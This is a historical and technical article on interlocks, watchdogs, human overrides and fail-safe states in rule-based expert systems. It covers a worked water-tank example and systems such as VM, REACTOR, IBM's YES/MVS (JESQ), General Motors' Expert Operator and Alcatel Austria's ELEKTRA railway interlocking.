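# Safety interlocks and fail-safe mechanisms in rule-based expert systems

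## Expert systems that act, and the ways of stopping them

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic or finding the fault in a machine. In a rule-based expert system, people write that knowledge as if-then rules, and the program works out which rules apply to each case. The early systems of the 1970s gave advice. During the 1980s, engineers began to build systems whose rules sent commands straight to equipment. The first with a detailed record is YES/MVS, which issued commands to a mainframe computer. One reason rules appealed to control engineers, according to Linkens (1990) in *AI in control systems engineering*, was that the usual numerical methods of designing a controller need a detailed mathematical model of the process, and nobody had one for many industrial processes. But an experienced operator could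 often explain what to do and when.

When an expert system controls equipment directly, a wrong rule can do damage before anyone reads the system's output. Engineers therefore surround the rules with interlocks, which block dangerous commands, and fail-safe mechanisms, which put the equipment in a safe state when something breaks.

### The rule cycle

Such an if-then statement is called a production rule. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, trace the idea to Post, who proposed production systems in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation. The "if" part of a production rule lists conditions, and the "then" part changes stored facts or sends a command. The facts the system currently holds about the world make up its working memory. A program called the inference engine runs the rules in a repeating cycle. It matches the "if" part of every rule against working memory.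 If several rules match, it picks one, a step called conflict resolution. Then it carries out the "then" part of the chosen rule, which usually alters working memory.

Engines differ in their conflict resolution policies. Some choose the rule with the most conditions, and others choose a rule that the programmer has given a high priority. A common policy is recency, in which the engine chooses the rule that matches the newest fact.

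Take a water tank with a level sensor and an inlet valve. The sensor sends the message "level low" as the water falls past 20 percent and "level high" as it rises past 90 percent, and otherwise sends nothing. Staff can also type in "batch ordered" when they want more water for production. Each message becomes a fact in working memory. There are three rules:

- **Refill:** IF "level low", THEN open the inlet and delete "level low".
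- **Cutoff:** IF "level high", THEN close the inlet and delete "level high".
- **Batch:** IF "batch ordered", THEN open the inlet and delete "batch ordered".

Suppose the inlet is open and the tank is filling. The sensor sends "level high", and a second later someone types "batch ordered". The engine uses recency, so it favors rules that match the newer fact, "batch ordered".

| Cycle | Facts in working memory | Rules that match | Rule chosen | Effect |
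|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "level high", "batch ordered" | Cutoff, Batch | Batch (newer fact) | Inlet stays open; "batch ordered" deleted |
| 2 | "level high" | Cutoff | Cutoff | Inlet closes; "level high" deleted |

Working memory is now empty, no rule matches, and the water is a little above 90 percent. This outcome is safe only because of which message came first.

### Four ways to flood the floor

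If the batch order instead arrives a second before the sensor's report, recency favours Cutoff, which closes the inlet. In the second cycle, Batch opens it again. Both facts are now gone, and the sensor does not send another message because the water is already past the 90 percent mark, so the tank overflows. Each rule is sensible on its own, but firing them in this order causes the overflow. Giving the safety rule, Cutoff, the highest priority is the obvious repair, but it makes matters worse because Cutoff then fires first whenever both facts are present, and Batch can undo it by firing second.

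A stale fact does similar damage with a single rule. The sensor reports "level low", but before Refill can fire, a technician halts the expert system for maintenance. Operators fill the tank by hand to 95 percent and shut the inlet. The sensor sends "level high" while the system is stopped, so the message is lost. When the technician restarts the system with its saved working memory, that memory still contains the hour-old "level low", so Refill opens the inlet of an almost full tank. Stefik (1982), in a tutorial on organising expert systems, warns that data values "may be missing, erroneous, or extraneous". Here "level high" is missing and "level low" has become erroneous.

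The rules may also fail to cover a situation. For example, if the sensor develops an electrical fault, it sends "sensor fault" instead of a level. None of the three rules matches this message, so the inlet stays as the last command left it. If that command was "open", the inlet stays open, and the tank is therefore not necessarily safe when no rule fires.

The last failure is a correct answer that comes too late. The water takes 40 seconds to rise from the 90 percent mark to the rim. If the engine has several hundred other messages to process when "level high" arrives and takes a minute to reach Cutoff, the water overflows before the engine issues the command to close.

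### The stops

An interlock prevents an action unless stated conditions hold. For the tank, it could be a float switch that cuts power to the inlet valve at 95 percent, with a spring that shuts the valve whenever the power is off. This stops the flood in all four cases because it acts on the valve, regardless of which rule fired or when. A programmer could instead store the water level in working memory and add "AND the level is below 90 percent" to the two rules that open the inlet. That would fix the harmful order, but it would do little about the stale fact, since the new condition would read the same out-of-date working memory, and nothing about the late answer.

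The float switch also has weaknesses. Sludge in the tank can jam both the level sensor and the float, which engineers call a common-mode failure because one cause defeats two supposedly separate channels. Lowering the float reduces missed hazards but causes more needless stops. A float at 70 percent would block safe filling, while one at the rim may let through an unsafe command because the valve takes time to close.

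A watchdog is a timer that the program must reset at regular intervals. For example, the engine might have to reset it every ten seconds, and only after dealing with all waiting messages. If a crash or a long backlog prevents the reset, the timer runs out and cuts the power to the valve. A watchdog detects only lateness, so it does not stop an engine from sending the wrong command on time.

An override is a person's power to stop, replace or force an action against the system's decision. On the tank, this might be a wall switch that disconnects the valve from the computer and a handwheel for turning the valve. The override should not be a fourth message for the engine to process, because it would then fail if the engine stalled. An override can also make things worse, since someone allowed to force the valve open against the float switch could cause the flood the switch is there to prevent.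 Designers have to decide whether to allow this.

How much these devices matter depends most on who carries out the commands. In advisory mode, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In closed loop, the system carries out its own actions without asking a person each time. The same three rules can run in either mode, with the program printing "close the inlet" in the first and closing the inlet itself in the second.

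### Where "off" is safe and where it is not

The valve springs shut because designers chose a closed inlet as the tank's fail-safe state, the condition they judged in advance to be least harmful when something fails. Closing the inlet is right if the worst outcome is a wet floor, but it might well be wrong if the tank supplied cooling water to a furnace.

Choosing a fail-safe default is relatively easy in railway signalling because a stationary train is in much less danger than one running into an occupied section of track. A signal that loses power should show "stop", or go dark and have drivers treat it as "stop". Passengers are delayed, but staff have time to find the fault. Likewise, an interlock that cannot confirm a required condition can leave the signal at "stop".

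A ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe adequately, cannot safely default to off. *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, by Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, describes patients just after heart surgery, many of whom need the machine to survive. Switching it off because of a sensor fault could kill a patient whom the fault itself had not harmed. The fail-safe state therefore has to keep the ventilator running, for instance at the last settings a clinician approved, with an alarm to bring a nurse. However, treatment moves from a stage in which the machine does all the work of breathing, through one in which it responds to the patient's own attempts, to a T-piece, a simple connector that supplies oxygen while the patient breathes unaided with the ventilator deliberately off. A fallback that suits one patient may therefore be dangerous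 for the next, or for the same patient a day earlier.

A nuclear reactor in an emergency needs its chain reaction stopped and its core kept cool. Nelson (1982) explains in *REACTOR* that if a pipe breaks in the system that carries heat away from the core, the plant shuts the reactor down automatically and an emergency system supplies cooling water. The cooling has to continue after the shutdown because radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off heat. An interlock that cut power to everything would stop the chain reaction but could let the core overheat.

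In those automatic plant systems, engineers also try to keep the control function separate from the safety function. The control function keeps a process where its operators want it, for example by maintaining the right level in the tank or enough steam for the turbine. The safety function keeps the process out of a small set of dangerous conditions, whatever the control function is doing. In the tank, the three rules perform the control function and the float switch performs the safety function. Using separate equipment makes the safety function independent of the control function and keeps it small. A plant gains control rules as it makes new products or its staff think of improvements, and each new rule can combine with the others in orders nobody foresaw, but a safety rule such as "no inflow above 95 percent" stays short enough to test completely.

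This distinction is easy to confuse with another, between two ways of using an expert system in a plant. Linkens separates direct expert control, in which the rules control the plant, from supervisory expert control, in which a knowledge-based system oversees a conventional controller. Supervision in this sense is still largely a control function. An expert system that adjusts a controller's settings is not a safety device just because it supervises the controller, and its errors reach the plant through that controller.

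### Advice only: MYCIN, VM and REACTOR

Around 1980 the best-known expert systems near dangerous processes were advisory. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) called it a consultation program in their title, *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, and a physician consulted it much as he might a colleague. It worked from what Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan, in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, call a "snapshot", the patient's condition at one point in time. Such a program has little need of a watchdog, because the physician can wait for a slow answer or go ahead without it.

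VM, the Ventilator Manager, took MYCIN's rules into intensive care, where the data keep changing. *Representation of Dynamic Clinical Knowledge*, which introduced the program in 1979, lists suggestions for corrective action and for adjusting the ventilator among VM's outputs. Fagan and colleagues describe how sensors at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco fed a monitoring system, which passed measurements every two or ten minutes to a computer at Stanford. The program sent back summaries and short suggestions for clinicians to consider, but it had no command channel to the ventilator.

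VM's rules handled some of the problems that arose with the tank. At the start of each new time segment, the first group of rules separated reasonable measurements from spurious ones, and the second determined the patient's stage of treatment. The stage mattered because a measurement that is normal at one stage can be abnormal at another. For a patient whose breathing was done entirely by the machine, VM's rules set the ideal range of expired carbon dioxide at 30 to 35 and counted it as high from 42. Once the patient came off the ventilator, other rules raised the upper limit, because carbon dioxide normally builds up then. If VM had relied on an outdated stage, it would have drawn wrong conclusions from accurate measurements.

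The designers also kept VM from reversing its suggestions whenever the measurements changed slightly. VM suggested moving a patient to the T-piece when the measurements were acceptable, but suggested abandoning the attempt only when they became very high or very low. The gap between these thresholds prevented the reversals, as the gap between 20 and 90 percent does for the tank.

Yet a clinician at the bedside had to check the most important conditions. In one printed trace, at 16:40, VM suggested considering the T-piece if the patient's blood oxygen was above 70 on a gas mixture of at most 40 percent oxygen, if the patient was awake and triggering the ventilator, and if the electrocardiogram was stable. This was effectively an interlock, since it tied an action to stated conditions. VM was designed to make such conditional suggestions when the right course depended on facts it did not have.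 To run the same rule in closed loop, an engineer would have needed a reliable sensor for each of those facts, including whether the patient was awake, or would have had to drop the condition. The rule for hyperventilation, breathing that removes too much carbon dioxide, waited until the condition had lasted more than eight minutes and then offered several remedies, among them a 15 percent cut in the volume of each breath. A closed-loop version would also have needed a way to select among them. By contrast, Dojat (1992) describes a later rule-based design, built on top of a simulation, with rules that "actually modify the settings of the ventilator".

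Fagan and colleagues describe VM's suggestions as "decoupled from actual changes" in treatment, because a clinician might have information that VM lacked or use different criteria. Staff had also put off T-piece trials for fear of disturbing the patient in the next bed. VM therefore could not assume that anyone had followed its advice, and its designers did not want it to interrupt the ward with questions, so it had to infer what had happened from the measurements. At 18:10 in the same trace, its output stated the assumption that the patient was starting on the T-piece. A closed-loop system cannot be certain that its own commands have taken effect either, since a valve can jam after the program has recorded it as closed.

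REACTOR, under development at EG&G Idaho in 1982, was meant to help nuclear operators diagnose and treat accidents. Nelson combined an event-oriented strategy, which deals with specific events such as a particular pipe break, with a function-oriented one, which deals with functions such as keeping the core cool. The function-oriented strategy can still help when an accident matches nothing on file, so it partly addresses situations that no rule covers. Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling were part of the plant rather than of REACTOR, so an operator who followed bad advice would still have had those systems as a backup. Nelson nevertheless warned that a wrong diagnosis or improper treatment could have severe consequences.

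The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for trials of a related aid, the Response Tree System, which assessed a reactor after an accident and recommended corrective actions. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984) describes controlled experiments on simulated accidents, in which some operators had the system and others did not. *Response tree evaluation* (1985) describes a second experiment, which tested an automated version with trained reactor operators. The trials measured how well the operators performed. This is the right measure for a system in advisory mode, because its advice has no effect until someone acts on it, and even good advice doesn't protect the reactor if the crew misreads it under pressure.

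In all of these systems, a person served as the interlock. In some respects a person is better at this than any float switch, because a nurse can notice that a sensor lead has fallen off even if no rule covers it. But a person can check the program only with enough time and some information from another source. A clinician who receives a suggestion every few minutes and can look at the patient has both. An operator who sees only the expert system's display has no independent reading and little reason to refuse a suggestion, so if the display is wrong, the operator will make the same mistake as the program.

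## 1984 to 1989: an expert system that issued commands to a mainframe

At IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, a research group removed that human check for part of each day. In 1982 the group began work on YES/MVS, the Yorktown Expert System/MVS Manager, which took over some of the duties of the centre's mainframe operators. MVS was the mainframe's operating system. *YES/MVS* (Griesmer, Hong and colleagues, 1984) describes the program as running continuously and exerting "interactive control" over the operating system. Klein, a member of the group, documented the part he had built, which he called JESQ, in *An Expert Systems Approach to Realtime, Active Management of a Target Resource* (1985).

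Computer operators at the time read messages from the mainframe at consoles. They responded with queries, which only retrieve information, and commands, which change something. YES/MVS received the same messages and could send the same queries and commands. It consisted of several expert systems, each for one kind of problem, such as hardware errors or faulty links between computers.

JESQ managed queue space, the disk area that holds jobs waiting to run and output waiting to print. If this space runs out, the operators have to restart the system, and all its users may lose service for a long time. Operators had many ways to free space, such as speeding up printing, copying large jobs to tape or refusing new work. But the written procedures were out of date, and each operator had favourite tricks that the others didn't always know, so a shortage could last for hours. Klein collected the tricks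 from the operators and turned them into rules in OPS5, a general-purpose language for production rules. This made the response to shortages consistent, but it also meant that a bad rule would affect every shift.

### Who could send a command

The group ran YES/MVS on a separate processor so that problems on the mainframe would not disable the program meant to handle them. The separation also meant that if YES/MVS stopped, the mainframe kept running and the operators could manage it manually.

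On that processor, the group divided the software among three virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. One exchanged messages with MVS, another ran the rules, and the third managed the operators' display. The display machine also looked up each command in a table to see whether YES/MVS could send it automatically or only recommend it. A manager could therefore let YES/MVS send a command that is easy to undo, such as a change to a printer setting, but require a person's approval for one that removes a user's work.

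This table was a limited interlock outside the rules. It determined whether YES/MVS could ever send a given command on its own, but did not check whether the command was right at that moment. A certified command would therefore pass whenever a rule generated it, even from bad data.

For a command that still needed approval, the operator could open a screen with a description of the situation, the reason for acting and the exact text of the command. The operator then pressed one of three keys: U-DO to have YES/MVS send the command, I-DID to report having done it already, or NO-DO to refuse.

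*A continuous real-time expert system for computer operations* (Ennis, Griesmer, Hong and colleagues, 1986) describes YES/MVS as both controlling the computer and advising its operators. According to Klein, JESQ ran in advisory mode during the day and with full authority at night. Operators could suppress particular actions and could change the mode through software switches. Even at night, JESQ could only recommend manual tasks, such as mounting a tape.

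Klein also kept JESQ from switching on an offline printer when space was short, though it could easily have sent the command. Switching the printer on would have helped, but it was dangerous if someone was changing the paper, and JESQ had no sensor to detect that. Its rule therefore asked the operator to investigate, much as VM left a nurse to check whether the patient was awake.

### Keeping the facts current

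Even a certified command can do harm if it is based on outdated information, and information about a mainframe goes out of date quickly. Users submit jobs, printers jam, and operators change settings without notifying the expert system.

JESQ updated its record of the mainframe only when the mainframe reported a change. After sending a command to switch on a printer, for example, it would not list the printer as on until the report came. Klein gives three reasons for not recording the expected effect as soon as the command is sent: the command may fail because of something that working memory leaves out, it may take a long time to act, and its effect may be impossible to calculate because other things have changed since. In the meantime, JESQ marked the facts that the command was likely to alter as "unreliable", and the rules that made operating decisions did not use them. In the water tank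 example, a position sensor on the valve could supply such a report and reveal a jam.

The method depends on a steady supply of reports. MVS sent a few automatically, but JESQ had to query it for the rest. JESQ normally queried the amount of free queue space every five minutes, or every 50 seconds during a shortage. If a reply got lost, the communications software put a time-out message into working memory, and a special rule sent the query again. Klein could not reuse the ordinary query rule because each firing also scheduled the next routine query, so every lost reply would have started an additional series of queries.

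Rule priorities kept the engine from issuing commands before it had recorded the reports it had received. When rules of several kinds matched, the engine first fired those that recorded incoming information, then those that set the level of urgency, then those that issued commands, and only later those that cleaned up old facts and sent new queries. The engine also collected new messages from the mainframe after every rule it fired. If three commands were waiting and a report arrived after the first, the engine could update the facts before it chose again, and the other two commands might no longer apply.

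Even so, JESQ always worked from approximate facts because, as Klein concedes, a printer may change its status a microsecond after reporting it. He also saw a danger that the connection to MVS could fail unnoticed, leaving the operators to assume that JESQ was still monitoring the queue. He argues that a program of this kind has to monitor its own connection and report a failure to the operator.

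### Taking the processor offline and bringing it back

JESQ's most drastic command took the mainframe's main processor offline, which stopped new jobs from starting and adding output to the queue. A second rule brought the processor back online.

The choice between them depended on five modes, which JESQ set according to the percentage of free space. It was in "normal" mode when at least 25 percent of the space was free, in "watch" from 20 to 24 percent and in "poke" from 15 to 19. The two modes below that were "solve" and then "panic". JESQ took the processor offline in panic mode and brought it back in any other mode.

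Klein reproduces a complete run in which both rules fire. One routine reading shows 72 percent of the space free, and the next shows 3 percent. JESQ enters panic mode, takes the processor offline and starts several other measures. An operator then happens to query the free space. JESQ picks up the answer, 8 percent, moves to solve mode and brings the processor back online. A later reply identifies the main cause, a million-line printout that a user was storing on the queue. JESQ would have copied it to tape at once in panic mode, but in solve mode it warns the user, waits ten minutes, and copies the printout only because the user has done nothing.

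In this run, free space fell from 72 to 3 percent between two consecutive readings, so a slightly larger printout could have filled the queue before JESQ had any reason to act. An old reading could also make JESQ bring the processor back too early, because the printed rules for changing mode test the percentage but not its age. Suppose the reading of 8 percent is 40 seconds old, and jobs already running have since used most of that space. JESQ would let new jobs start when the queue was nearly full, and would not correct the mistake until the next reading arrived. Asking every 50 seconds shortens the time JESQ can rely on an old reading but does not eliminate it.

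A reading that hovers around a threshold causes a different problem, repeated switching between modes. JESQ raised the limit on the size of jobs that a printer accepted in poke mode and restored it in watch mode. If free space drifted between 18 and 20 percent, JESQ would keep changing the limit back and forth. Klein therefore put a gap between the thresholds, as VM's designers had done. JESQ left watch mode when free space fell below 20 percent and returned to it from poke mode only when space reached 22 percent. Klein admitted that a swing between 18 and 22 percent would defeat this safeguard but expected such swings to be rare, because operators had observed that free space usually moved by only a few points unless someone took a significant action.

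That reassurance is weaker for the processor than for the printer. Stopping all new jobs and letting them start again are both significant actions. Free space could recover while the processor was offline, then fall sharply once the processor returned, sending JESQ back into panic mode. A margin of a few points would do little to prevent that cycle.

Klein also had to keep JESQ from undoing an operator's decision. If an operator took the processor offline for repairs while the queue was almost empty, a rule that brought back any idle processor whenever space was plentiful would have switched it on during the repair. So whenever JESQ took the processor offline itself, it stored a goal to bring it back, and it could do so only if that goal was still present. If an operator brought the processor back first, another rule deleted the goal. The goal was held in working memory. If JESQ restarted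 without it, JESQ would treat the processor as if an operator had taken it offline and leave it offline needlessly until somebody intervened, which is usually the better way for such a mechanism to fail.

The run contains several other changes that JESQ had to reverse after the emergency:

| Change during the shortage | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Main processor taken offline | JESQ brought it back at 8 percent free space |
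| Space readings every 50 seconds | JESQ restored the five-minute interval |
| Printer limit raised from 30,000 to 99,999 lines | JESQ restored the old limit |
| Tape-copying job started | JESQ cancelled it |
| Million-line printout copied to tape | JESQ listed it for the operator to consider bringing back |
| Shared printer taken from another system | No command in the run gives it back |

JESQ left the printout on tape because automatic restoration could have refilled the queue and started the whole process again. It is harder to explain why JESQ did not return the printer to the other system. Klein describes the settings as back at their original values when the run ends, but the trace lists every rule firing and none of them returns the printer. This may be a small omission from a demonstration, but a table of certified commands cannot catch this kind of mistake, because every command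 JESQ sent was permitted and the fault was a missing command.

JESQ kept almost no history of its own actions, so its rules could not detect when every remedy had failed and it should call a systems programmer. Klein sketched a replacement that would call for help if three rounds of one kind of remedy had failed within half an hour and it had recently tried to gain time, but he built no part of it. At night, JESQ had full authority over the queue but no way to hand the problem to a person.

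### Breaking the mainframe on purpose

Klein would have preferred to test JESQ against a simulated mainframe, but MVS was too complex and changed too often for anyone to build one. Instead, he went through the rules with the operations staff in what he calls "rule walkthrus". He also fed JESQ invented mainframe replies, which exposed syntax errors and simple mistakes in logic but could not reproduce delays.

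For the rest, he used the real computer and caused the faults himself. In "random sabotage", he filled the queue with many kinds of jobs, disabled important devices, and watched how JESQ responded. In "controlled sabotage", he manipulated particular resources to test rules that most shortages would never trigger. The second method matters for any safety mechanism because ordinary operation triggers the rules for the worst emergencies least often.

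Klein carried out the severe experiments outside the main shift, but they still disrupted some users. A test might also cause JESQ to print an enormous dummy file, and the computing centre did not want to pay for the paper. Some faults were hard to reproduce, especially when a command kept failing because of something in MVS that JESQ's working memory did not represent.

Klein found that testing JESQ in advisory mode, where operators could catch bad commands before they went out, gave a misleading picture. JESQ could produce recommendations faster than a person could carry them out, so old ones piled up on the screen, sometimes several about the same device, and many had expired by the time the operator reached them. An ignored recommendation was also ambiguous, because the operator might have thought it was wrong or might have been busy. And since nobody wanted a flood of advice, advisory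 tests avoided the heavy traffic that JESQ would have to handle when it acted alone. A good record in advisory mode is therefore useful evidence about individual recommendations, but much weaker evidence about how the program behaves at full speed.

Klein reports that he had tested "most actions" in the rule base and that the operators who watched had judged the results correct, but he had not collected enough data under experimental conditions for a formal evaluation. Tests of this sort also do not search a rule base for contradictions and gaps, as formal checking does. Yet JESQ already had full authority at night. This was probably a defensible risk for a computing centre, where the worst likely outcome was a restart and some angry users, but the same evidence would not justify closed-loop control of a ventilator.

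### Expert Operator at General Motors

In the first version of YES/MVS, each expert system sent its own queries and commands. Two expert systems working on different problems at the same time could therefore issue conflicting commands, according to *Expert Operator*, a 1989 paper by Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues. Better rules for queue space could not fix this structural weakness. Certification would not have prevented the conflicts either, since two commands can each be acceptable alone but harmful together.

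IBM responded with YES/MVS II, a set of components for building such systems at many sites. General Motors Research, which ran several MVS computers with more than 60,000 console messages a day, used it to build Expert Operator. General Motors had first tried a library of short programs, each of which responded to one type of message. These programs worked for simple cases but not for problems that took several steps to solve or required knowledge of the whole installation.

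In Expert Operator, every query and command passed through one component, the model manager, which also kept the only record of the computers' state. The rules that made decisions could read this record but could not contact the computers directly. Developers had to prepare an entry for each command in advance, listing the messages it might produce, so a rule could not send a command they had not planned for.

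The model manager also extended JESQ's treatment of doubtful facts. It recorded the source and time of each incoming message. It marked data as invalid while a query or command that might affect the data was awaiting a reply, because a half-processed reply could leave the record in a state that had never existed. If repeating a query could do harm, the manager delayed the second request or used the first reply for both. It ignored replies to queries it had not sent, since their meaning could be ambiguous, but it did record events that MVS reported without being queried. A query that went unanswered for too long triggered a separate rule, as the delay might be the first sign of a fault in the computer. This check works like the watchdog on the tank, but it times the equipment instead of the expert system.

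Developers set the system's authority to act for each problem rather than for each command. Expert Operator handled each problem it detected in either advisory or active mode. In advisory mode, it gave the operator a suggestion containing all the commands of the proposed solution, with a line of explanation on request. This shows the operator the plan more clearly than a series of separate commands would. But each approval also covers more commands, so an operator who objects to one command out of five may have to reject a sensible solution or approve that command anyway.

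If several solutions were available, a rule chose the one intended for the most severe problems. It broke ties by expected effectiveness and then by the least disruption to the computer. A drastic remedy rated slightly more effective would therefore beat a gentle one intended for equally severe problems. Developers could also write rules that suspended less important work during an emergency, or that replaced one solution with another halfway through. These rules could prevent conflicts, but developers had to foresee each conflict and write a rule for it.

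Some of Expert Operator's remedies were blunt. Every three minutes, it inspected the queue for the stage that reads a job's instructions and purged any job that had been there for more than a minute. This stage is normally so fast that its queue is empty, but jobs can also back up there because another program has locked a set of data, so the purge could remove a job that had nothing wrong with it. The rule for runaway utility jobs was more careful. A programming error could make such a job resubmit itself as fast as possible and fill the system. Expert Operator waited until the total number of these jobs was abnormally large, then identified the ones that were repeating and ended only those.

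General Motors gave up one protection that the first version had. Expert Operator ran as a workload under MVS itself instead of on a separate processor. Chekaluk and colleagues do not discuss the safety implications, but a crash of that copy of MVS would be a common-mode failure, since it would also take down the automatic operator.

The company nevertheless gave the program more autonomy than JESQ had. Developers put new rules into production in advisory mode almost as soon as they wrote them, and full active use began a few months after the first rules. By 1989 all but the newest rules ran in active mode, and the system ran unattended on weekends and at other off-shift times. An operator's power to refuse or reverse a command was of little use then, so the installation depended on the model manager, the choice of solutions and the quality of the rules.

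The new structure made the rules easier to build and probably easier to check. Chekaluk and colleagues estimate that a shared record of the computers' state typically cut the number of rules needed for a problem by at least half. Expert Operator took about 1.5 people 15 months and delivered roughly 40 percent of the functions of the first YES/MVS. That system had taken about 15 person-years, but the General Motors team had IBM's components to start from. The evidence on safety is weaker. The paper credits the system with better reliability and availability based on the tasks it performed, and its developers acknowledge that such benefits are difficult to measure. They give no count of harmful commands that went through or of useful jobs the program purged by mistake.

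## 1985 to 1995: rules as the safety check in Austrian railway signalling

In the mainframe systems, rules chose the commands, and operators, tables and other software had to catch the bad ones. Engineers at Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signalling, reversed these roles in their ELEKTRA system, where a conventional program chose the commands and an expert system checked them.

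ELEKTRA controls a station's signals and points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. Railway engineers call this kind of system an interlocking because it blocks combinations of signals and points that could lead to a collision or derailment. Older interlockings did this with mechanical bars or electrical relays. Alcatel Austria began developing its electronic one in 1985, according to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995).

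The expert system was part of the design from early on. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, presented at a symposium in 1986, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a separate safety module to guarantee the safety of the whole system. They wrote its checks as production rules in OPS83, a successor to the language Klein had used for JESQ. The prototype they were building for ELEKTRA had roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions, which are statements that must always hold, such as "no signal shows proceed into an occupied section of track".

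The finished system has two channels. The logic channel, written in a procedural language (in which the programmer spells out the steps in order), computes the commands. The safety channel holds safety rules that Alcatel's engineers wrote in their own rule language, PAMELA. A safety-relevant command takes effect only if both channels agree on it. The engineers called the safety channel a "safety bag", a term now used for any separate monitor that checks another program's commands, or the state they produce, against safety rules and can block the commands.

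### A route over a set of points

In a small invented station, a single line runs past signal A to points 5, where it divides for platforms 1 and 2. A train is waiting at signal A, which shows stop, and the signaller asks for a route to platform 2. Points 5 lead to platform 1. The logic channel produces three commands: move points 5 towards platform 2, lock them there, and change signal A to proceed.

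Moving the points requires a separate check that no other route is using them and that the track over them is empty, because a train could derail if the rails moved beneath it. Changing the signal requires more facts, which the table shows for a case where the same route is requested for two trains, one in the morning and one in the evening.

| Condition for changing signal A to proceed | Morning | Evening |
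|---|---|---|
| Detector shows points 5 fully over towards platform 2 | Yes | No, they stopped partway |
| Points 5 locked | Yes | No |
| Track over points 5 empty | Yes | Yes |
| Track at platform 2 empty | Yes | Yes |
| No conflicting route set, and departure signals at stop | Yes | Yes |
| All these reports are recent | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | Signal A changes to proceed | Signal A stays at stop |

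In the morning both channels agree and the train enters the station. In the evening a stone jams the points halfway. Suppose the logic channel has a programming error and records the points as moved and locked as soon as it sends the commands, instead of waiting for a report, as Klein did in JESQ. It then issues the command to clear signal A. The safety channel reads the detector, finds that the points are in neither position and blocks the command. Every signal stays at stop, and the train waits until someone removes the stone. Trains for platform 1 also have to wait, since the points don't lead there either.

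The safety channel has to keep checking after a command is approved, because the facts can change. If the detector loses contact while signal A shows proceed, the safety channel should return the signal to stop. That may come too late for a train already close to the signal, so railways also keep the points locked until the train has passed. A command to set a signal to stop should take effect without waiting for the channels to agree, since blocking it would leave the more dangerous setting in place.

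The order in which rules fire matters much less here than it did for the water tank, where one rule opened the inlet after another had closed it. If every safety rule can only block a command, and one block is enough, no later rule can undo an earlier block.

Situations that no rule covers need more care. An unforeseen message left the tank's inlet unchanged, but in a checker the outcome depends on what the rules describe. If they describe dangerous situations and the checker allows everything else, it will miss any danger that nobody thought of. If they describe the conditions for permission, as in the table, and the checker blocks everything else, an unusual but safe movement causes a needless stop, which is usually acceptable on a railway.

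### A rule engine that accepts interruptions

Expert-system languages of the 1980s were poorly suited to this work. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) write in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control* that they developed PAMELA "out of frustration" with tools that could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. Theuretzbacher had worked on the OPS83 prototype. He and Barachini mention that Alcatel Austria was using PAMELA to build an expert system of hundreds of rules for monitoring railway stations. They do not name the system, but it was probably ELEKTRA's safety channel.

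One difficulty was that a report of a train entering a section could arrive while the rule engine was still matching rules against older facts. Computers usually handle urgent events with an interrupt, which suspends the running program until the event has been handled. But an interrupt during matching can corrupt the result. In Barachini and Theuretzbacher's example, a new fact should produce twelve rule matches, but an interrupt arrives after six and removes the fact along with those six matches. The engine then resumes and adds the other six, which depend on a fact that no longer exists. The engine itself would create this stale information, unlike the earlier stale fact, which came from a missed message.

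PAMELA therefore completes each addition, change or removal of a fact before it does anything else. Changes from interrupts wait in queues ordered by priority, and the engine empties the queues after each of these operations, even if the current rule has not finished. The language also has "demons", rules that fire as soon as their facts match, even if another rule is halfway through its "then" part. A demon would be a good way to set signal A to stop when a train appears on points 5.

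A demon may delete or change a fact that the rule it interrupted is still using. PAMELA provides two functions that let a rule test whether a fact still exists and whether it has changed, but Barachini and Theuretzbacher leave it to the programmer to use them. If the programmer forgets one in a safety rule, the rule could approve a signal based on a fact that is no longer true.

Their speed measurements are encouraging but don't show whether PAMELA is fast enough for a safety check. They ran small benchmark programs on an IBM personal computer, and on one of them PAMELA was about twice as fast as OPS83. Another benchmark ran out of memory on that computer in both languages. Part of PAMELA's speed gain came from letting similar rules share tests, but sharing can also slow a program down. In one of their examples, the run time would fall if 10 percent of the combinations of facts passed a shared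 test, but rise if 50 percent did. The speed therefore depends on the contents of working memory. A safety channel needs a guaranteed maximum response time, and average benchmark times don't establish one.

A late answer does no harm when the channel is deciding whether to clear a signal, because the signal shows stop in the meantime, but it can be dangerous when a signal already shows proceed and the track ahead is no longer clear. An engine error could be worse than a delay. If one of the optimisations lost a match, the safety rule that depended on it would not fire even if the rule was correct, so the safety case has to cover the engine as well as the rules.

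### Three computers and two programs

Kantz and Koza describe protection against both physical and design faults. A physical fault is a breakdown, such as a failed memory chip. A design fault is a mistake someone built in, such as the premature record of the points in the evening example.

ELEKTRA handles physical faults by having three computers do the same work at the same time, so that if one breaks down, the other two can outvote it. On-line recovery then lets the repaired or restarted computer rejoin the others while the station stays in service. This improves availability, but it does not protect against a design fault if all three computers run the same program, because they would all make the same mistake at once and the vote would not detect it.

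ELEKTRA uses two channels to protect against design faults. Engineers build the channels by different methods, an approach called design diversity, so that they are less likely to share a fault. A procedural program and a set of rules have little code in common, and the two languages need different translation software, so a compiler mistake is less likely to affect both. Two channels can't provide a majority vote, but ELEKTRA doesn't need one because a signal can stay at stop if the channels disagree about it.

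Swedish State Railways used two programs in a similar way to control points and signals around Gothenburg, according to Knight and Leveson in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red. This response wouldn't work in an aircraft, because the flight controls have to keep working. In the Airbus A320, according to Powell, Arlat and colleagues in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, each flight control computer has a control program and a monitoring program of different design. If they disagree, that computer disconnects its outputs and another takes over.

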